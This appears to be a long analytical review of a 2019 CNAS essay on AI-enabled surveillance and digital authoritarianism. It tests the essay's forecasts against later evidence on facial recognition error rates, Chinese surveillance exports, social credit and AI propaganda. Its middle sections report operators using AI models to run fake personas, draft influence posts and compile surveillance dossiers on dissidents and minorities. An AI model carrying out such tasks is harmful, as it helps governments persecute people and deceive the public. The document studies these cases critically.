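# Richard Fontaine and Kara Frederick on AI-enabled surveillance and digital authoritarianism

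## Before 2019: internet freedom and the technology of surveillance

*The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* is an essay by Richard Fontaine and Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2019. They argued that AI, facial recognition and large-scale data analysis would strengthen authoritarian governments, first in China and Russia and then, through exports, in what they called "second-tier tyrannies". They expected the tools to mature over roughly ten years. Most of that time has passed, so readers can now check the forecasts, while democracies are still arguing about how to respond.

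The essay is about what is usually called digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or punish its population in order to keep power. CNAS's own term, "high-tech illiberalism", also covers the spread of these practices abroad. The definition depends on how a government uses the technology. Detectives looking for a kidnapper and secret police looking for people who went to a rally may use the same cameras and software, but they differ in whom they are allowed to look for and whether anyone can stop them.

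### The authors in March 2019

CNAS (2019) named Fontaine chief executive on 21 February, three weeks before the essay came out. He had joined CNAS as a senior fellow in 2009 and had been its president since 2012. Before joining CNAS, he spent more than five years as foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, including during McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, and he had also worked at the State Department and the National Security Council.

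Frederick spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department and was a senior intelligence analyst for a Naval Special Warfare Command. She then helped create and lead Facebook's counterterrorism analysis programme. *Kara Frederick on Fox & Friends* (2019), a CNAS notice of a television interview about the essay, lists her as an associate fellow in CNAS's Technology and National Security program.

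CNAS works on American defence and foreign policy and presents itself as bipartisan. In 2011 it had more than 100 funders, including foundations, government agencies, corporations and individuals. It acknowledged that some had an interest in the subjects it wrote about, and said it kept sole editorial control. Its starting point is American national security, which helps explain why the essay treats surveillance technology largely as a contest between kinds of government and less as a question of privacy law.

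### The bet on an open internet

Eight years earlier, in 2011, Fontaine had considered the opposite question of whether digital technology would bring autocrats down. Protesters had just forced out Hosni Mubarak in Egypt, and Fontaine and Will Rogers, a CNAS research associate, wrote that Facebook had "helped topple a dictator", words that CNAS (2011) used to announce their report.

Fontaine and Rogers (2011), in *Internet Freedom*, separated two ideas that politicians often treated as one. Freedom *of* the internet means that people can speak, meet and associate online without censorship, surveillance or attacks on their websites. It extends an old right to a new medium, and one can support it without expecting any political result. Freedom *via* the internet is the prediction that more freedom online will help to produce more freedom offline. Obama administration officials said publicly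 that they supported only the first. Fontaine and Rogers thought the second was plainly a motive too, since the State Department was training and equipping dissidents, and they wanted the government to acknowledge that motive.

They called the technology "a double-edged sword" and gave examples of activists and governments using it. Activists in Tunisia and Egypt had used Facebook to bring protesters into the streets. In Iran, the government had put photographs of protesters on a website and asked the public to name them. Syria restored access to Facebook and YouTube in the middle of the Arab uprisings, and some human rights activists suspected that it did so to watch who used them. The internet's effect in Egypt was unclear. Mubarak's government cut off the internet for five days and the protests grew, which might mean that the internet mattered little, or that losing it drove angry people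 out of their homes. They conceded that most of the evidence for or against the prediction consisted of case studies, anecdotes and theory.

They nevertheless endorsed what Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had described as a bet on an open internet, judging it "one worth making". They reasoned partly that dissidents and dictators both behaved as though the internet could change politics, and that more than 40 countries were censoring it or significantly repressing its use in other ways. This is weaker evidence than they suggested, because a nervous government will censor things that pose no real danger to it. They also argued, more convincingly, that if the United States gave up its efforts, the balance would almost certainly shift towards the autocracies, whatever the internet's effect on democracy turned out to be.

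The report's discussion of the "dictator's dilemma" matters most for what came later. Clinton had used the term to mean that an autocrat can repress the internet or enjoy its full economic benefits, but not both. Egypt seemed to fit, as experts at the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, estimated that the five-day shutdown cost 90 million dollars or more. China did not fit. It censored heavily and grew fast, and its restrictions helped obedient domestic firms, such as the search engine Baidu, by keeping out foreign competitors. Fontaine and Rogers said that nobody knew whether the dilemma existed, and suggested that China might be an outlier because the money and staff it devoted to control "may not be replicable elsewhere". Other governments would then have to use cruder methods that hurt their own economies.

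### Snowden, and what had changed by 2019

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to leak documents about American mass surveillance. The leaks immediately harmed the internet freedom agenda. Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the issue, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that American credibility as a champion of free expression was "undoubtedly damaged". Human Rights Watch (2014) observed that many governments, including democratic ones, had become more assertive about how the internet should be run.

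Fontaine (2014), in *Bringing Liberty Online*, accepted most of this. He wrote that Washington had been used to scolding other governments for monitoring their citizens, and that now "the tables have turned". He still supported the internet freedom agenda. CNAS's *Reenergizing the Internet Freedom Agenda in a Post-Snowden Era* (2014) sets out his recommendations, which included that US agencies weigh the full costs and benefits of their surveillance decisions and that the government be more open about its requests for data. He also wanted the United States to ask foreign governments to adopt principles on surveillance, to argue that a free internet brings prosperity, and to use trade agreements and public diplomacy. These proposals are sensible, but greater openness about surveillance does not end it, and any American official who warned another country against buying cameras from China would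 have to expect a reply about Snowden.

In 2019 Fontaine still held much of his earlier position. CNAS introduced its project on high-tech illiberalism by saying that the "same digital technologies that connect people" also served repression, which repeated the earlier idea of technology as a double-edged sword. But while he and Rogers had thought in 2011 that China's methods might be too expensive to copy, he and Frederick now expected lesser autocracies to buy them.

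The cost of labour explains much of the shift. The repression that Fontaine and Rogers described in 2011 needed many people, including an estimated 250,000 Chinese commentators who earned a small sum for each pro-government post, cafe owners in Saudi Arabia who handed over lists of customers, and officials who took phones from refugees at the Libyan border. If software can do much of the watching, a poorer government can afford more of it. The suppliers had changed too. The 2019 essay put China at the centre, whereas most of the companies that the 2011 report named as reported or alleged sellers of filtering and monitoring equipment were Western, among them Cisco, McAfee, Nokia and Alcatel. The 2011 report also named China's Huawei.

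Face recognition software also became far more accurate between 2013 and 2018, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body that tests algorithms from developers around the world. This extended surveillance beyond the internet to people such as dissidents who stayed off Facebook, since it is difficult to cross a city without showing one's face.

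### How facial recognition works

A live system that looks for wanted people in a crowd goes through four steps.

1. It detects a face in the video picture and cuts it out.
2. A neural network converts the cut-out into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
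3. The system compares the new template with each template on a watchlist and gives every comparison a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches a threshold that the operator has fixed in advance, the system raises an alert.

Developers use different scales for the score, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person, as NIST cautions in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The operator chooses the threshold a score must reach to count as a match. Raising it reduces false matches, where the system declares two different people to be the same person, but lets more wanted people go undetected. Detectives who search a database after a crime can do without a threshold and review the best candidates themselves. This would not work for a camera over a busy street, because somebody would have to review candidates for every passer-by.

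In an invented example, cameras scan a million faces in a day. Ten belong to people on the watchlist, and the system flags nine of them. The false-match rate for everyone else is 0.1%, so one passer-by in a thousand sets off a false alert.

- True alerts: 9
- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,990, or about 1,000
- Share of alerts that are right: 9 out of about 1,009, or 0.9%

So more than 99 out of 100 alerts from a system that sounds 99.9% accurate are wrong, because the people it is meant to find are so rare. Catching all ten of them instead of nine would barely help, since just under 1% of alerts would still be correct. Cutting the false-match rate to a tenth would help more, but there would still be about 100 false alerts and only nine true ones.

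NIST's one-to-one test, which compares pairs of photographs, provides real error rates to compare with these invented ones. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that an algorithm from the company Iris ID, slightly better than the middle of a field of more than 350, missed 1.08% of true matches at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. A street camera compares each face with the whole watchlist, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. At that setting, the chance per passer-by is about 0.1% with 1,000 names, the figure in the example, and about 1% with 10,000 names, or some 10,000 false alerts a day.

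The leading algorithms do better. In NIST's test of searches through large databases, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, with false alarms held at 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August 2026 that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. These results come from visa, border and police photographs, for which people mostly stand still and face a camera. Pictures from the street are usually worse, which makes matching less reliable. Even in its own tests, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images the scores were too weak to tell true matches from false ones without human review.

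False matches are also more common for some groups than for others. With one algorithm in NIST's 2025 material, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a wrong match, but that explains only a factor of about three. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer can avoid the worst of the problem by choosing the right algorithm.

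### Who pays for a false alarm

A thousand wrong alerts a day is a serious problem for a police force that answers to courts, because its officers need a lawful reason for each stop and the people they wrongly detain can sue. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Regulators can also shut a system down. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after the system it used to look for shoplifters produced thousands of false matches.

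A government that tolerates wrongful stops avoids most of these problems. The stops still take police time, but a large city's force can stop and release a thousand people in a day. The government can also lower the threshold for an alert so that the system misses fewer targets, and accept several thousand false alerts. The stops may even help it, if people who expect the cameras to get them stopped stay away from demonstrations. But if nearly every alert is wrong, officers may start to ignore them.

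The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many people a government wants to find. Suppose that 10,000 of the million passers-by are on the watchlist, because the authorities have listed a whole movement or minority, and that the system again catches nine in ten of them. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, about 90% of alerts are right. A list that long would push the false-match rate up towards 1%, but even then nearly half of alerts would be right. Live facial recognition is therefore least reliable for the task that democratic police usually cite for it, finding a handful of dangerous people in a crowd, and much more reliable for a state that has put a large part of its population under suspicion.

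## March 2019: the essay and its forecasts about propaganda and scoring citizens

The CNAS essay begins with what governments were already doing in early 2019, such as the data-driven policing of Muslims in Xinjiang, and predicts that these methods "may soon look like the quaint tactics of yesteryear". New tools would let a government persuade, watch and sort a whole population, and would in time become cheap enough for the "second-tier tyrannies" too. The forecast rested on a claim about data. People had seen the internet as a liberating technology because it spread information faster than censors could react. But by 2020 the world would have more than 30 billion connected devices producing data, and new chips would make that data easier to sift. Fontaine and Frederick thought the advantage would pass to whoever could collect and process it all, and that a regime bent on stability might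 feel "virtually compelled" to try.

That explains why an autocrat would want the tools and might be able to run them, but it does not show that the tools change what people think.

Much of the essay describes things that already existed, including Russian bots, forged voices and Chinese blacklists. Few of its forecasts have dates. Fontaine and Frederick predicted that bots would "soon" pass for people, that forged video would "soon" convince viewers, and that facial recognition could be as common within a decade as smartphone cameras were in 2019. They gave no probabilities and did not say how widely the technologies would have to be used for their forecasts to be correct.

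### Microtargeting

Microtargeting means using data about a small group or one person to tailor a message to them. In 2019 it mostly meant dividing people into segments by personality, age or habits and tailoring content to each segment. Russia's Internet Research Agency had reportedly done this during the 2016 American election, using Facebook data to write for voters partly by race and ethnicity. Fontaine and Frederick expected AI to find the people most susceptible to a message and to customise it for whole populations. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency, had called this the "industrialization of propaganda".

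The Chinese firm GoLaxy has come closest to building such a system. In *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Vanderbilt University announced what two of its professors had found in nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy documents. According to The Record, the firm collected huge amounts of social media data, used it to profile each person, and had generative AI write messages tailored to them. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people.

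The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarised a later analysis by the research group Doublethink Lab, which found about 23 million household registration records in GoLaxy's database, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. The analysis found detailed profiles of only 170 Taiwanese politicians. GoLaxy therefore had basic data on almost everyone, but it seems to have closely studied mainly public figures and a few thousand accounts.

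The Vanderbilt professors concluded that GoLaxy had apparently run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied giving technical support to activities in either place. According to the researchers, the company has worked with senior Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, but Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The professors acknowledged in a discussion with Lawfare that the effect of any such campaigns is very difficult to measure.

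Experiments give a better idea of whether tailoring persuades. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had people discuss political issues with AI models, and tried three ways of fitting the argument to the person:

- They told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why.
- They trained models on such answers together with nine personal details, such as age and party.
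- They trained a second model on the same information to pick the most persuasive reply.

Personalisation helped a little, but larger models and additional training helped much more. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations and found that the changes that most increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims.

This counts against the essay's view that more powerful microtargeting would make it easier to influence thought. A government that wants to persuade people seems to need a good AI model more than a file on each person. But the participants had already agreed to talk to an AI. The experiments did not test whether personal data can identify the people most open to a message, as the essay also forecast, or whether those people would read it.

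### Bots and paid commenters

Fontaine and Frederick forecast that bots, or automated accounts, would soon be indistinguishable from people online and would later do the work of China's "50 Cent Army" of paid commenters. Researchers at New York University had found that bots produced half of the tweets from accounts focused on Russian politics during the 2014 invasion of Crimea and the months after it. Those bots mostly did repetitive tasks, whereas a language model can write a new comment each time, in whatever character its operator describes.

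The technology can now do most of this. Candid.Technology reported on an operation, apparently run for profit, that used Anthropic's model Claude to manage more than 100 invented people. Claude wrote their comments and determined when each should comment, like or share. Many fake accounts are still easy to spot, but often for reasons other than the writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) exposed a Chinese operation in which the clues included stock profile photographs, default user names and material from earlier campaigns.

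China still uses paid commenters, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. These figures come from the user's own reports, and officials may exaggerate to their superiors. Private firms also employ people for this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

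Most of what such teams post gets little attention. The user linked to law enforcement recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments.

A Russian case in the same OpenAI report suggests that this is because propagandists still have to find an audience, even though AI has made writing easier. An operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and six accounts on X each posted a different one. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

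OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it cannot see what Chinese teams do with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. Its reports may therefore omit operations that were more successful.

There is better evidence that propaganda can change what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian group known as Storm-1516 invented the stories and used social media influencers to spread them. One claimed that Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts that contained both words. In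 the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy. That is a large share, though the count includes posts that mock or debunk the story. Much of the success also came from using influencers who already had followers.

Bots can also silence people without persuading anyone, and the essay expected them to denounce activists and attack rivals. The Chinese operators claimed to have provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account and that searches returned the imitations instead, but it could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

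The propaganda researcher DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but acknowledges that it is still unclear whether any of this changes public opinion.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is audio, video or an image forged with AI to look or sound authentic. The software learns a face or voice from existing recordings and generates new ones. In 2019, forged voices were more advanced than forged video. The company Lyrebird could imitate a voice from one minute of speech, while the essay called a video by the Chinese firm iFlytek of Donald Trump and Barack Obama speaking Mandarin "far-from-perfect". Fontaine and Frederick correctly predicted that convincing video would come soon.

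On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

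Fontaine and Frederick treated AI as a way to create and target propaganda, and did not foresee that chatbots would also repeat it. Chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story in the first hours after it appears, before any reliable source has rebutted it. Storm-1516 may not have planned for chatbots to spread its stories. The Council on Foreign Relations published its account on the eve of the election, too early to measure any effect on the vote.

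Other AI-made videos have been far less successful. A Russian operation that OpenAI followed used an AI-generated newsreader to praise Russia's role in Africa. Its 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that news media had cited them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more old-fashioned forgery, a fake research institute promoted with AI-written posts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The people behind the site apparently thought that looking academic would help them more than an AI-generated presenter, although this campaign also reached only a small audience.

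### Software that reads posts

Fontaine and Frederick said that one of the tools they described did not yet exist. It would analyse people's writing alongside other data to estimate each person's trustworthiness, patriotism and likelihood of dissent. Simpler versions were already in use in 2019. Facebook scanned posts for signs that someone was considering suicide, and Predictim, a Californian start-up, rated potential babysitters by their social media posts. Such software usually had to be trained on many labelled examples of each category, whereas a language model can apply a new category from a written instruction and summarise what it finds.

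Chinese platforms now score their users, though mainly for breaking rules. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI carries out much of China's online censorship. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has a system that gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and penalises repeat or serious offenders more heavily. The system can also check group chats inside companies. Baidu's system blocks a post, limits its spread or sends it for review, depending on how likely the post is to break the rules. A high user risk score reflects past offences rather than an estimate of loyalty, though the two will overlap for people who keep posting about politics.

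The software still needs human help with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues reviewed 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, which most commonly offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about 420 to 840 dollars) a month. Many reviewers also help to automate their own work by reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers can improve it. Commercial Chinese models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because few customers would pay for improvements. The state has funded language models for minority languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in them.

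Security agencies want something closer to what the essay describes. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it.

Stronger evidence came in September 2026 from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that governments used Claude to analyse information about people and select targets for surveillance. An intelligence office for religious affairs in China had replaced "many teams of analysts" with one office and an AI assistant, which produced thousands of investigations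 a month. In Mali, one consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) added that the targets of such operations included ethnic minorities and dissidents.

These cases support the essay's central economic claim better than anything that has happened in propaganda. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least 500,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Mali could never have paid for a force that size, but it could pay one consultant. Fontaine and Frederick expected poorer governments to buy such tools from China, but this one came from an American company that could close the account,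 which would not be possible if a government ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

Investigations that take little effort may still be inaccurate. If few people are planning to protest, most of those a system flags will not be planning to, for the same reason that most alerts from a street camera are wrong. Officials can check the results before they act, and Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, found that people still make most public security decisions in autocracies. But an office that produces thousands of investigations a month cannot check each one very carefully.

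### Social credit

Fontaine and Frederick saw China's social credit system as an early move towards political scoring. They quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the government hoped by 2020 to "assign every citizen a rating" for behaviour at work, in public and in financial dealings. They reported that local governments were already penalising people for jaywalking or paying bills late, and that blacklisted people could not buy high-speed train tickets.

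The blacklists were real, but the national rating never arrived. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* describes a collection of separate experiments:

- blacklists for serious violations of the law
- a government system of financial credit reports
- commercial credit scores from technology firms
- city schemes that record behaviour and combine rewards with punishments

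Only the city schemes much resemble the rating in the essay, and just 19 of about 330 cities had one.

One reason, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, was that the project involved many agencies with different interests and no common data standards, so officials could not combine its parts. Chinese lawyers also objected that "credit" should have little to do with minor misconduct such as eating on the subway, and that blacklists restricted people's rights without justification. By 2021, according to MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, the system's main purpose had become enforcing existing laws.

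The government is still trying to unify the system. In March 2025 it issued 23 measures that cover individuals, companies and public bodies, according to China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The state magazine Beijing Review listed debt defaults among the problems they address. The new scoring rules, though, are for companies. A national standard for rating firms' compliance with regulations took effect in June 2025, according to Zumholz's *Comprehensive Score* (2025). The government published a plan for a unified evaluation of enterprises in April 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Rules that let companies apply to have negative records removed took effect the same month, CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* reported. A national social credit law was still a draft in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development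 Law*.

The essay was therefore wrong about where political scoring would develop. Social credit has become mostly a way to enforce laws and regulate business, though it can do real harm, for example to a debtor who is barred from fast trains. The police, intelligence offices and the platforms' censorship systems find and sort possible dissidents instead, and people have much less chance of learning that they have a score there, or of challenging it.

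## 2019 to 2026: facial recognition, China's exports and the evidence

Before the police can sort people, they need records of what people do. In *The Razor's Edge* (2020), a CNAS report on digital surveillance, Frederick described how governments collect and use such records. She divided a surveillance system into sensors that gather data, networks that carry it and processing that turns it into conclusions. Each part makes the others more useful. A city with thousands of cameras produces more video than its officers can watch, so it needs software to search the footage and a fast network to deliver it. Frederick expected surveillance to become cheaper, need fewer people and spread everywhere.

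In Xinjiang, the police combine all three in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sensors in the region include facial recognition checkpoints, licence plate trackers at petrol stations and "data doors" that collect information from SIM cards. Officials have also demanded voice samples and 360-degree photographs from some residents. The platform combines biometric records with data on behaviour and flags people for possible detention. CNAS put the number of Uyghurs in re-education camps at about 1.5 million, and with that many suspects even error-prone software is useful to the police.

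Frederick conceded that the system was far from perfect in Xinjiang and the rest of China. Local authorities had bought systems from different companies, and the systems often could not exchange data. Telephone companies did not share enough location data, so local police built their own trackers and ended up with duplicate databases that sometimes contradicted each other. Most cameras had no facial recognition. In later testimony, CNAS (2023) still called many of the systems "fragmented and imperfect", but pointed out that China's internet censorship had begun that way too.

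Frederick replied that the gaps may not matter much for deterrence. People cannot tell which cameras recognise faces or which databases are connected, so they may behave as if every camera recognises faces and every database is connected. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about what people do when the police acquire the technology.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, provide the best evidence so far. They studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and what the contracts do for the firms that win them. They combined several sets of records:

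- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports
- almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that public security agencies signed with facial recognition firms
- the software that 7,837 facial recognition firms registered with the government, and the 176 export deals that the economists could find for them

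One city police department in Heilongjiang, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

The economists first compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest did. But something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both increases.

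Weather helps separate the two, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to sign a software contract. The economists took 18 daily weather measurements and noted whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, then measured how purchases responded to only the unrest those combinations predicted. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

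This larger figure needs some caution because the procedure divides the data at random, so the result varies from run to run. The median of 100 runs was 0.24, close to the simple comparison. Weather alone also did not strongly predict unrest, so the method works only by combining it with unrest elsewhere, which is not random as the weather is. Still, both methods gave results in the same direction, and the police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. In the year after they bought AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that software makes surveillance cheaper by replacing labour.

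The effect on later unrest is harder to measure because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it may have more unrest even if it works. The economists therefore studied periods when the weather favoured protest. Such weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already owned more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

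That supports Frederick's model, since the sensors seem to have needed the processing to be effective. It fits her argument about deterrence less well, because if people feared every camera, cameras alone should have reduced unrest. But people rarely know what their local police have bought, so the fear may be about equally strong all over China, and a comparison between prefectures would then miss it.

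The main weakness is that the earlier purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A prefecture that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have recruited more informants. The economists checked several alternatives, including past unrest, police hiring and officials' career incentives, and none accounted for the result. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect. But the economists could not test every alternative, and the effect of facial recognition on its own is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when they adjust for population. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it covers the harshest surveillance in China poorly. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

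The contracts also helped the firms. After a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent high unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of almost 49%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting as firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest, although very few firms exported at all. The export finding is a correlation, because it compares different firms and does not use the weather.

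This adds a mechanism that the essay's forecast about exports lacked. Chinese police pay firms to develop the technology and give them data to train it on, so the firms then have a tested product to sell. A CNAS commentary (2021) had described the same process at companies such as Hikvision and iFlytek, which worked with the authorities in Xinjiang and could then market their tools abroad as "tried and true".

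### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, then studied international trade in the technology in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (current version April 2025). They began with 1,300 sources that Feldstein had gathered for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). Only 313 of the sources recorded an actual trade deal. The economists added deals from company websites and the news, for a total of 1,636 between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed closely by the United States with 215.

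The two countries had different customers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Importing countries | Deals with all exporters | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more overall, partly because they are richer. After adjusting for wealth and distance, and using China's exports of other advanced technologies as a baseline, Beraja and colleagues found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports favoured neither group. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern. Neither did decisions by Microsoft, IBM and Google to restrict their own sales, because American exports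 had, if anything, favoured democracies more before the first of those decisions in 2018.

Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase was seven to ten percentage points higher. Strong democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. The economists think that unrest may cause the purchases, because purchases did not rise before the unrest. But this study does not use the weather to isolate the effect of unrest, and yearly data cannot show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year, so it is safer to treat the finding as a correlation.

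Elections became less free and fair in weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The economists do not claim that the technology caused this, since a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Buying more from the United States during unrest was associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. One of the 21 countries that bought more from China later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

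The data on deals come mostly from public announcements, so secret deals are missing. American companies may be especially reluctant to advertise sales to autocrats, but China still stood out when the economists removed the United States from the comparison.

### The essay's own cases

Fontaine and Frederick used Moscow, Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Egypt as examples, and these support the argument to different degrees.

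Moscow is the essay's strongest example. Fontaine and Frederick reported that the city had about 5,000 cameras with facial recognition, which could match faces to passport databases, police files and the social network VK. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that the city was using facial recognition on protesters, and *AI-tocracy* cites that report as evidence of political control. But Russia did not have to rely on China for this. Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* that Russia has its own surveillance companies, which also export.

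Fontaine and Frederick wrote that the Chinese firm CloudWalk had sold Zimbabwe's government a mass facial recognition system, and that the system would send millions of people's facial data to China, where CloudWalk could use it to improve its algorithms. Feldstein also named Zimbabwe as a recipient of Chinese surveillance technology, which supports the first claim. But a sale does not prove that the government installed a working system, let alone that the data reached China. The second claim was a prediction, and the essay gave no evidence that any data had been transferred.

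Venezuela's system relied on a smart-chip identity card rather than facial recognition. People needed the card to get health care and subsidised food, and according to Human Rights Watch it might also record whether they had voted. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Chinese company ZTE stored the data and had staff inside the state telephone company to help run the programme. The government had power over people because they needed food, and ZTE made it easier to keep track of them.

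For Egypt, the essay quoted a spokesman's promise that the new capital would have "cameras and sensors everywhere" and a command centre "to control the entire city". It did not name a supplier. The quotation is good evidence of what the government wanted, but it does not show that China was exporting anything.

Uganda is a better example of what Fontaine and Frederick feared. Feldstein cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials spy on political opponents, including by intercepting encrypted messages. Uganda later agreed to buy a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

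### A Chinese plan or local demand

Many researchers think that accounts like the essay's overstate China's role in the spread of surveillance technology. An article in War on the Rocks argued that demand for the technology, and its use, depend more on local politics than on "Chinese grand strategy".

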